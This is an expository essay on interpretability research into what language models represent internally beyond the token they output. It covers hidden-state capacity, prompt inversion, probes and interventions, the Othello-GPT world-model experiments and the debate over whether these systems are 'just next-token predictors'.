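# What a language model represents internally beyond the token it outputs

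## From the model's internal state to one token

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a sentence, the software around the network picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. In the first and longest phase of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of existing text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

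Each run of a language model yields one token, but between the input text and that token the network computes large vectors of numbers. These vectors could hold a good deal that the token doesn't show, such as a board position, a map, or a plan for how a sentence will end. People who say these systems are "just predicting the next token" are assuming that the network works out only what that token requires, which is a reasonable first guess. If a model's weights are public, anyone can record these vectors and alter them. The main difficulty is deciding what a vector would have to do to count as representing something.

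### One forward pass

Engineers call one run of the network over a text a forward pass. Almost all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them, and their forward passes follow much the same steps. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) illustrate these steps in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with the prompt "The cat sat on the", which this section also uses.

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and a lookup table called the embedding maps each token to a vector. At this point, the vector for "cat" is the same in every sentence.

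The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which adds two corrections to every vector. The running total at one position after a given layer is the hidden state, which interpretability researchers also call the residual stream. The first correction comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state, compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and adds a mixture of the values, weighted towards the positions whose keys match best. Through attention, the state at "sat" can come to include the fact that a cat is doing the sitting. The state at "cat" never depends on "sat", because attention doesn't use later positions. The second correction comes from a small ordinary neural network that works on each position separately.

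After the last layer, only the hidden state at the final position matters for the next token. A matrix called the unembedding multiplies it and produces one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution, and with it the network's own work ends. A few lines of code outside the network make the choice. They may take the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, or draw one at random. For the thinking mode of its open-weight model Qwen3-8B, Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, recommends dividing the logits by 0.6, which sharpens the distribution, and then drawing from no more than the 20 most probable tokens, with a further cut-off at 95% of the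 probability.

The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the next pass begins. The software has kept a key-value cache, which holds the keys and values that every layer computed at earlier positions. The new position attends to this cache, so the network doesn't recompute the earlier positions.

### The arithmetic for Qwen3-8B

Qwen's configuration file for the same model gives all the sizes. A hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. There are 36 layers, and in each of them every position leaves 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers apiece. The vocabulary has 151,936 entries. (The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 151,669 for the tokenizer, a difference that changes nothing below.)

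| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | log₂(151,936) | about 17.2 |
| One hidden state | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| Cache entry for one position | 36 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 16 | 1,179,648 |

One hidden state therefore has room for about 3,800 times as many bits as the output token, and the cache entry for one position has room for nearly 70,000 times as many. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for hidden states of 2,560 numbers and gets 40,960 bits, against about 15 for a token, a ratio of roughly 2,700 to one. The survey uses this gap to argue for letting models reason in vectors instead of text.

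Both figures are upper limits. *Beyond tokens* (2026) states that the information a sampled token gives about the hidden state cannot exceed the token's entropy, which in turn cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The entropy gets near 17 bits only when all 151,936 candidates are about equally likely, which practically never happens in ordinary text. If two tokens have a probability of one half each, the entropy is one bit. The figure for the hidden state counts the bits used to store it, many of which may be noise. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore counts only the reliable bits per number. With one reliable bit per number, Qwen3-8B would still have 4,096 bits in each state, some 240 times the upper limit for a token.

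So the room is there on any reasonable count. Room tells nobody what is in it.

### What survives the choice of a token

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess models that reason in vectors, describes choosing a token as a collapse in which everything else the hidden state held, such as several plausible next steps, disappears. This is true for a person who reads only the text, but only partly true for the model, because the cache is still available on the next pass.

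*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) specifies which earlier states the network can use. When it computes layer ℓ at position t, it can draw on the states (t′, ℓ′) with t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ, meaning earlier positions at lower layers. Suppose a useful intermediate result first appears in the output of layer 30 in a 36-layer model. At later positions, layers 31 to 36 can attend to it, but layers 1 to 30 cannot. The output of layer 36 never enters the cache. The model therefore has to output a late result as a token before the whole network can work on it again. This is also why it helps a model to write out its intermediate steps, because each written step passes through all the layers again.

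Wang and colleagues tested whether a model loses anything when only the chosen token returns to its input. At each step, their modified transformer combines the previous top-layer state with the token's embedding and feeds the result into the bottom layer. With a billion parameters and up to 400 billion tokens of training text, these models matched or came close to standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and they often produced shorter written reasoning. The top-layer state apparently contains useful information that the token lacks. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because part of its training runs the network two or three times over the same text and so uses more computation per token.

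The cache also holds more than a copy of the words at each position. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Positions Are Not Facts* by altering the cache. They gave models short histories of facts followed by an update. One history states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien, that Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. The update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. The model is then asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Qwen3-32B answered 97% of 600 such questions correctly when it could attend to the whole history. When the researchers let the model process the whole history and then blocked all attention to the outdated record, accuracy was still 82.3%. When they also recomputed the later cache entries without access to that record, keeping all position numbers the same, accuracy fell to 44.8%.

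The entries for later tokens had stored the old link while its source was still in the context, and the model used it after the source was removed. Two smaller models showed the same pattern, with scores falling from 74% to 32.7% and from 80.2% to 60.3%. Moving the existing entries to new positions without recomputing them changed the scores by about one point at most, so the change in position did not cause the drop. But Qwen3-32B did better on questions about the current facts after recomputation, scoring 95.7% against 84.2% without it, presumably because the old link had been interfering.

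### Three gaps

A claim that a model "has more inside than it shows" can refer to at least three different gaps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Sampling picks one token from the model's probability distribution, so a reader of the text doesn't see the other tokens the model assigned probability to. Seeing them requires only an interface that returns probabilities, not access to the model's internals.

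The next-token distribution preserves almost all the information in the final layer's hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, a single matrix multiplication produces 151,936 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who has the matrix and the exact probabilities can in general recover the final state, apart from whatever the last normalisation step removed. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses this low dimension to compress whole distributions without loss. The distribution preserves less of the information in middle layers and at earlier positions, where a state can contain information that the final layers use to favour one word and then discard.

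A model's weights contain what it learned in training and stay the same from one text to the next, while its hidden states are temporary and specific to one text. While a model adds two numbers, its weights may well be able to supply the capital of Peru without any hidden state representing it. "The model knows X" can therefore mean that the weights would produce X under the right prompt, or that X is active in the current computation. The experiments on planning or on unspoken suspicion require the second meaning.

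### Why the amount of information proves little

Two lines of work have measured how much information can be recovered from a model's next-token distribution or from a hidden state. Both found a great deal, but these results are weak evidence about what the model represents.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tried to recover the prompt from a single next-token distribution. They ran Meta's Llama-2 7B on 2.33 million instructions, recorded the probability of each of its 32,000 tokens as the next one, and trained a second, much smaller model to reconstruct the instruction from those probabilities. The second model recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and its token-level F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous tokens, was 78 out of 100. For the chat version of Llama-2 7B, it recovered 23% exactly. A comparison system that was given the chat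 model's written answers instead of its probabilities recovered many of the words, with an F1 of 65, but no whole prompts. Many prompts can lead to the same answer, so the text, unlike the probabilities, leaves open which prompt was used. *PTP* (2026), a later method that generates the prompt backwards from the response, therefore defines the task as finding some prompt that yields the response.

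Much of the information that revealed the prompts was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's distributions later in the text. The usual measure of difference between distributions, which gives most weight to likely tokens, can shrink to nothing with distance from the swap, but the individual bits of the probabilities still differed. The choice of synonym thus affected the probabilities of words that the model would almost never have produced. A likely token's probability was more useful to the inverter than an unlikely one's, but the inverter worked poorly until it had nearly the whole distribution.

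Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts never lead to exactly the same final-layer state at the last token. In outline, the proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the parts of a transformer are. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. Training doesn't undo the result, because a step of gradient descent cannot squash a region of positive volume onto such a thin set.

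The theorem assumes random initial weights from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions, a limited number of training steps and, in effect, exact arithmetic. Because real computers round, the team also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models. They found no two states closer than their threshold of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt position by position, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in the small model GPT-2, it made no errors and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the hidden states at all positions of a layer, and recovering the prompt efficiently from the last state alone remained an open problem.

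"Invertible" applies here only in a restricted sense. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that most components of a transformer can map different vectors to the same result, but that the map from token sequences, which are a sparse set of possible inputs, is one-to-one.

In one sense, the last hidden state does contain a full picture of whatever the text describes, but that sense is nearly useless. The theorem applies even to untrained networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It also covers every fact that follows from the prompt. If the prompt lists the moves of a board game, those moves determine the final position, so a state that identifies the prompt also identifies the position, whether or not the network has ever worked it out. By the same reasoning, a state for "4,817 × 3,962 =" contains the product. The prompt and the weights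 together determine everything in a hidden state, but facts can differ in how much computation it takes to extract them and in whether the rest of the network uses them.

### Probes, lenses and interventions

A probe measures how easily a property can be read from a model's hidden state. The researcher runs the model on many texts, records the hidden state at some layer and position, labels each state with the property's true value, and trains a small classifier to predict that value from the state. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the state with a threshold. The researcher then tests the probe on texts it was not trained on. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a random true case ranks above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

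The probe has to be simple because of the injectivity result. A powerful enough classifier could in principle reconstruct the prompt and do the whole computation itself, so its success would not be evidence about the model. Even a linear probe can mislead, because it may pick up a word that happens to go with the right answer or have enough parameters to fit nearly anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 warning about having too many parameters and add controls. They train the same kind of classifier on data obtained without access to the model, such as word overlap between premises and conclusion or the vectors of an unrelated text encoder. They also shuffle the labels and keep whole types of problem out of the training set. Another useful control is to probe a copy of the network with random weights.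 If the probe does as well there, training didn't put the fact where the probe found it.

The logit lens requires no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, normally used after the last layer, to the hidden state of an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Researchers use it to see what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, reports that the logit lens gives unintelligible lists in the earlier layers. Their Jacobian lens, which estimates how a state would on average influence present and later words, corrects for changes in what directions mean between layers.

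These methods only read the model's state. A fact can be readable from a hidden state even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether the model uses the fact, researchers have to change the state during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. In one technique from the Anthropic work, researchers pick two directions that represent two words, measure the state's component along each, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the model then continues as though the second word had been represented instead of the first, that is good evidence that it was using the first. Zhou and colleagues also intervened, on a larger scale, in the cache.

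Interventions need controls as much as probes do. Any disruption to a network can change its output, so Zhou and colleagues also blocked an equal number of tokens in an irrelevant note to measure the general effect of blocking. An edited state may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the odd output that follows may simply result from damage. A drop in performance alone is therefore weak evidence. Damage is a much less likely explanation when the model gives the specific new answer that the researcher predicted.

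### Encoded, used, expressed

This leaves three separate claims about a piece of information. It is encoded if a simple probe can decode it from the hidden state. It is used if changing it there changes the output in the predicted way. It is expressed if it shows in the model's text. The experiment by Villuri and colleagues includes a case where it would be a mistake to infer one of these claims from another, as people easily do.

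Researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each had some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning, such as an added negation, made the other half invalid. The model answered YES all 1,200 times. Going by its answers alone, it can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

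A linear probe on the model's hidden states distinguished true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.96. For each of 30 kinds of argument, the probe was trained on the other 29 and tested on the one left out. Word overlap alone reached 0.76 and an unrelated text encoder 0.64, so surface features don't account for the result. When the false conclusion had nearly the same words as the true one in a different order, the probe's AUC was still 0.90, though there were only 73 such cases.

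So the model encoded the verdict but did not express it in its answer. The difference between the logits for YES and NO, which can be read without a probe, ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. This difference favored YES on every problem, which suggests a bias toward YES rather than concealment. Moving the threshold to a single value that the researchers fitted on other kinds of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information missing from the text was therefore lost between the distribution and the token, and only a little between the hidden state and the distribution.

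It is harder to tell whether the model used the verdict. Something correlated with validity clearly affected the logits, but this doesn't establish that the direction the probe found was responsible. Testing that would require changing the state along that direction and measuring how the logits change.

Philosophers have required more than this before calling something a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the main theories. The internal state must carry information about the world and be a cause of what the system does. Reasoning with it should follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map does. Finally, it should have arisen through a selection process, and they think training counts as one. They argue that language models meet all five conditions, but leave open whether the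 models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act. The information condition corresponds roughly to "encoded" and the causal condition to "used". None of the five requires the system to put its representations into words.

They also want a representation to be something that can be false, which matters in experiments. Suppose a probe on a game-playing model indicates a black piece on a square where the real board has a white one. Either the probe is bad, or it reads the model correctly and the model represents the board incorrectly. Researchers can tell which by checking whether the model's next moves fit the real board or the one the probe indicates.

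## The Othello board inside a model trained only on moves

Board games suit this kind of test because a short program can work out the true position after any list of moves, and researchers can compare that position with what a probe finds. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. A game might begin "F4 D3" and run to as many as 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player put a disc. The training text didn't include the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

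### Why legality depends on the whole position

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Li and colleagues label the rows with letters, starting from the top, and the columns with numbers. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. All the enclosed discs change colour, and a single move can capture along several lines. A player without such a move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

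The list of moves includes each square only once, when a player fills it, and doesn't record captures. A disc that Black places early may change colour several times before the game ends. Whether a square is a legal move depends on the current colours along every line leading away from it, and those colours depend on all the captures so far, so the last few moves aren't enough to determine it.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. All the weights, including the vectors for the squares, started at random, so nothing in the network indicated at first that C4 lies next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 games between human players, keeping the rest for testing.

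The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction in 0.01% of test positions. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

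### Reading the board from the hidden states

The network might choose legal moves with a low error rate without computing a board, so Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe used the hidden state at the latest move to predict whether its square was black, white or empty. They tried both linear probes and slightly more powerful ones, neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error each kind reached at any layer.

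| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on one with random weights. The nonlinear probes recovered nearly the whole board, and Li and colleagues concluded that the networks represented it in an essentially nonlinear form.

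Because the probe is nonlinear, it may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises about this result. The row for random weights answers most of this worry. A random network also preserves a good deal of information about earlier moves, but the same kind of probe could not recover the board from it. Training must therefore have added something to the hidden states that let the probe recover the board. The probe could still have done the last step of the computation itself, and it later turned out that it had.

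### Flipping one disc

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed it during a run. They picked a square and a new colour for it, then gradually adjusted the hidden state at the latest move until the probe's output for that square matched the new colour. If the model uses the information the probe decodes, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board.

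A game that is one move old is enough to show what such an edit should do. Black opens with F4 and captures E4. Black now has discs on D4, E4, E5 and F4, and White has only D5. It is White's turn. Suppose a researcher edits the hidden state so that E4 counts as white. The rules then give these legal moves for White:

| Square | Real board | Board with E4 flipped to white |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | legal, captures D4 | legal, captures D4 |
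| F5 | legal, captures E5 | legal, captures E5 |
| F3 | legal, captures E4 | illegal |
| C4 | illegal | legal, captures D4 |
| E6 | illegal | legal, captures E5 |
| G4 | illegal | legal, captures F4 |

F3 was legal only because it trapped the black disc on E4 against D5, so it becomes illegal once E4 is white. The new white disc also serves as an end point for three other lines, so the flip should remove one legal move and add three, none of them on a square that touches E4. It would be very hard to produce this pattern by damaging the network. The altered board also cannot occur in real play, because it has three black discs and two white ones, while any opening move leaves four black and one white.

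Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind on longer games. In half of them, the altered board was one that legal play can't reach. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. In the example above, N is five, and a model that ignored the edit would make at least two errors, by including F3 and omitting at least one of the new squares. Measured against the altered boards, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. After the edit, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06.

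The result for unreachable boards is more informative because no game in the training data could have passed through such a position. The model can't have been recalling moves played there, so it must have worked out legal moves from the contents of the board.

Changing one layer is rarely enough to make the edit last, because the layers above it also attend to earlier positions in the game, where the old board is still represented. In one case that Li and colleagues show, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

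They also used such edits to find out which discs matter for a given prediction. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was predicting good players' choices and not just legal moves.

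### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network represented the board linearly after all. They used the same trained network and the same kind of linear probe but changed the labels, marking each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

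A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m and p have the same sign and white when they differ, so its colour is the product m × p. Suppose the hidden state contains both m and p as simple directions. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, a·m + b·p + c, and call the disc black when the sum is positive. The two black cases require

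a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

which add up to c > 0. The two white cases require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

which add up to c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, even though the state contains everything needed to name the colour. A network with one hidden layer can compute the product, and this was presumably the step that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues had added.

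The old score fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, and a linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

A failed linear probe shows only that the property, as the researchers labelled it, isn't available as a weighted sum. The information may still be there under another description. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, such as the assumption that black and white are the natural categories for an Othello board. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and the rules are the same for each, so representing discs as "mine" and "yours" lets it use one set of calculations for both colours. A successful nonlinear probe can also mislead researchers. It may be combining simpler features that the network represents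 separately, so its success doesn't establish that the network has the exact quantity the researcher named.

The new labels also made the edits simpler. Instead of making many small adjustments, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector to the hidden state at each layer. In the example with E4, that vector would be the one for "E4 is mine", since White is about to move. On their test set, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the older method did. They could also erase a disc, which no legal move can do, by adding the vector for "empty". In that case, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

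### A second game and a second kind of hidden fact

Random games are an unusual kind of text because every legal move is equally likely, so a perfect predictor only has to identify which moves are legal. This left open whether a model trained on human games would also represent a board, especially as the probes had done worse on the Othello model trained on them.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict records of real chess games one character at a time, with no information about the rules. Linear probes recovered the board state from the model's hidden states, and editing this representation of the board changed the model's moves accordingly. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites later chess research that also found that probes recover which piece is on which square, and that changing those features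 shifts move probabilities predictably.

Karvonen also found that the model estimates how skilled the players are. Skill is not part of the position or the rules of chess, but it helps with prediction because strong and weak players often choose different moves from the same position. He derived a vector for player skill from the hidden states and added it during play, which multiplied the model's win rate by up to 2.6. A random disturbance would rarely improve play, so damage is an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that the model could play better than it ordinarily did. It had been trained to predict players' moves, whether good or bad.

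### The objection that the board is a bag of local rules

Othello-GPT has to rebuild the board position at every move, largely in parallel, from the whole list of moves so far. It can't keep one position and update it after each move for a whole game, as a person would. From earlier moves, a layer can use only what lower layers computed, so updating the board this way would take at least one layer per move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a full game has 60 moves, and the network has 8 layers.

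Researchers have identified some of the parts the model uses to track the board. Empty squares are easy to identify because a square is full if its token has already occurred. The first layer's attention copies this information to the current position, and a probe placed right after it separates empty from full squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move captured.

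Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a rule that one neuron follows. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the opponent of whoever moves next. This is right if the move on A4 captured B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

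Two of Singh's co-authors, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, had worked on the 2024 analysis that found this neuron and argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". The capture rule is the same everywhere on the board, so a programmer would write it only once. A network that needs a special rule for the top of column 4 seems to have learned many separate cases without learning the general rule, which is a reason to doubt that it has a world model.

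Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much of the network works like this. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions such as "Is E2 mine?", to predict how strongly the neuron responds to a position. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network kept nearly all its accuracy when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but lost much of it when they removed the neurons.

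They then tested individual rules, such as a move being legal because of a certain diagonal or row. For each square, they switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one such pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. On the 48 squares away from the centre, the probability of the legal move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions that should have been affected, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their method misses. They mention research by Maar from the same year on circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and don't follow such local rules.

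For most of the game, the evidence indicates that the network uses these local heuristics to build a board and to read legal moves off it. The neuron for A4 changes the representation of three squares, and many neurons in layers 5 and 6 respond to patterns on the board. The editing experiments also support this, because flipping a disc in the middle of the calculation would have no orderly effect if the later layers ignored the board. Heuristics that led straight from past moves to legal moves would make the board unnecessary and seriously weaken the claim that the model contains one.

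The case is weaker for the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probe's board first became fully correct with the layer where the predicted moves did. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct first, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when they counted only the squares that make each legal move possible. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may use a simpler test. But it still uses the board, since edits made after move 30 brought the average error down from 1.99 to 0.11.

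The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has grasped the rules of Othello as general principles. A collection of local rules can be right almost always and still fail in unusual combinations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves, whereas Li and colleagues had looked only at its top choice. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. Cao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the hidden states could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds apart, so the network encodes a good deal about legality even where its predictions are imperfect.

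The model's internal board has other weaknesses. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that squares that don't affect the next move are represented less well than the rest, though still better than chance. The training data also matter. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

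### Seven more models

Using a separate probe for each of the 64 squares leaves out how the squares relate to one another. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that square and colour are distinct concepts in Othello, and that independent probes don't capture this structure. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, made a similar criticism and also noted that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they looked for evidence that doesn't require a probe.

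Researchers trained seven language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move as their top choice less than 0.1% of the time. After training on only 20,000 games, the models that started without training on language had error rates between about 24% and 38%. Prior training on language usually made the results worse. When the fully trained models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This increase is larger than one would expect, since a legal first move leads to another ordinary position.

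Yuan and Søgaard then asked whether different models had learned the same thing. They took the final hidden states of two models for the same games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. They did this both with and without giving the algorithm the pairs of matching states. On random games, the average similarity after mapping was between 74% and 93% with the pairs and between 73% and 97% without them. For the top candidate moves they displayed, the square with the most similar vector was a neighbouring square, which suggests that the models had learned some of the board's geometry.

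Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier papers had offered, which is hard to accept. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves in roughly 27% to 38% of random-game positions, so what the models shared wasn't an accurate board. The comparison also used the final hidden state, which is close to the prediction itself, and two models that predict the same moves will have similar final states however they compute them. Yuan and Søgaard also made no edits to the models' internal states, so their results don't show whether the models use what they share. Their error rates do extend one finding of Li and colleagues to larger models and other designs. Given enough games, very different transformers learn to predict legal moves almost perfectly from lists of moves alone.

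## Why training on the next token produces more than the next token needs

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet its hidden states also record squares that don't affect the next move. A network that recorded only what it needed for that prediction would leave those squares out. Researchers and commentators have long disagreed about how much a system has to learn to predict text, but in very small cases the answer can be worked out exactly.

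### From predicting text to modelling its source

People who expect a text predictor to learn about the world reason roughly as follows.

1. Training lowers the model's average loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.
2. What comes next in a text depends on what its writer saw, knew and worked out, as well as on the words so far.
3. Most long passages are new, so a model can't predict them by looking up a stored copy.
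4. A model that predicts new passages well must therefore compute something that stands in for what the writer saw, knew and worked out.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" (quoted in Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an internet transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer, a model has to predict how the professor understands the question, what she knows, and how she applies it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that can predict a physicist's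 new answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim applies only to a model that predicts well enough, and it leaves open whether any particular model does. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in the professor's answer are ordinary English that a model can predict from grammar and style, so a model could reach a fairly low loss and still get the physics wrong. Even a model that predicts well enough could use any method that produces the right predictions. Othello-GPT, for example, computes its board with a large collection of local rules that no programmer would choose.

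The best-known opposing argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on form can't learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the statistical patterns of their messages well enough to replace one of them in small talk. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful reply because it doesn't know what the words refer to. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings linguistic forms together according to how they usually combine,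 without reference to meaning.

The octopus example is a weaker argument than the definition behind it. An octopus that had overheard thousands of conversations about improvised weapons might give good advice on fending off a bear. Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood the advice, but the bear example would no longer support them. Their definition is also compatible with the Othello results. A network recovered the board from lists of moves, so form alone can reveal a good deal of the structure behind a text. But nothing in the training connects "E4" with a physical square, and any other game with the same structure would have produced the same lists.

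### Levels of description

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who call AIs "just" next-token predictors confuse several levels of description. He compares humans and AIs at each level.

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | evolution | AI companies |
| What the learner practises | predicting the next sensory input | predicting the next token |
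| What it acquires | a world model and methods such as carrying the one | probably much the same |
| How the hardware does it | patterns of neural activity, some shaped like a torus | vectors, some arranged along a helix |

The second row relies on predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by constantly predicting their sensory input and adjusting their connections when they are wrong. A child may have learned addition partly by predicting what the teacher would say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing sums is thinking about numbers, not about upcoming sensations or having children. Likewise, training a model on next tokens doesn't mean that its internal computation consists of thoughts about tokens. Alexander admits that the popular comparison between token prediction and reproduction mixes up two rows of the table, since evolution corresponds to the companies.

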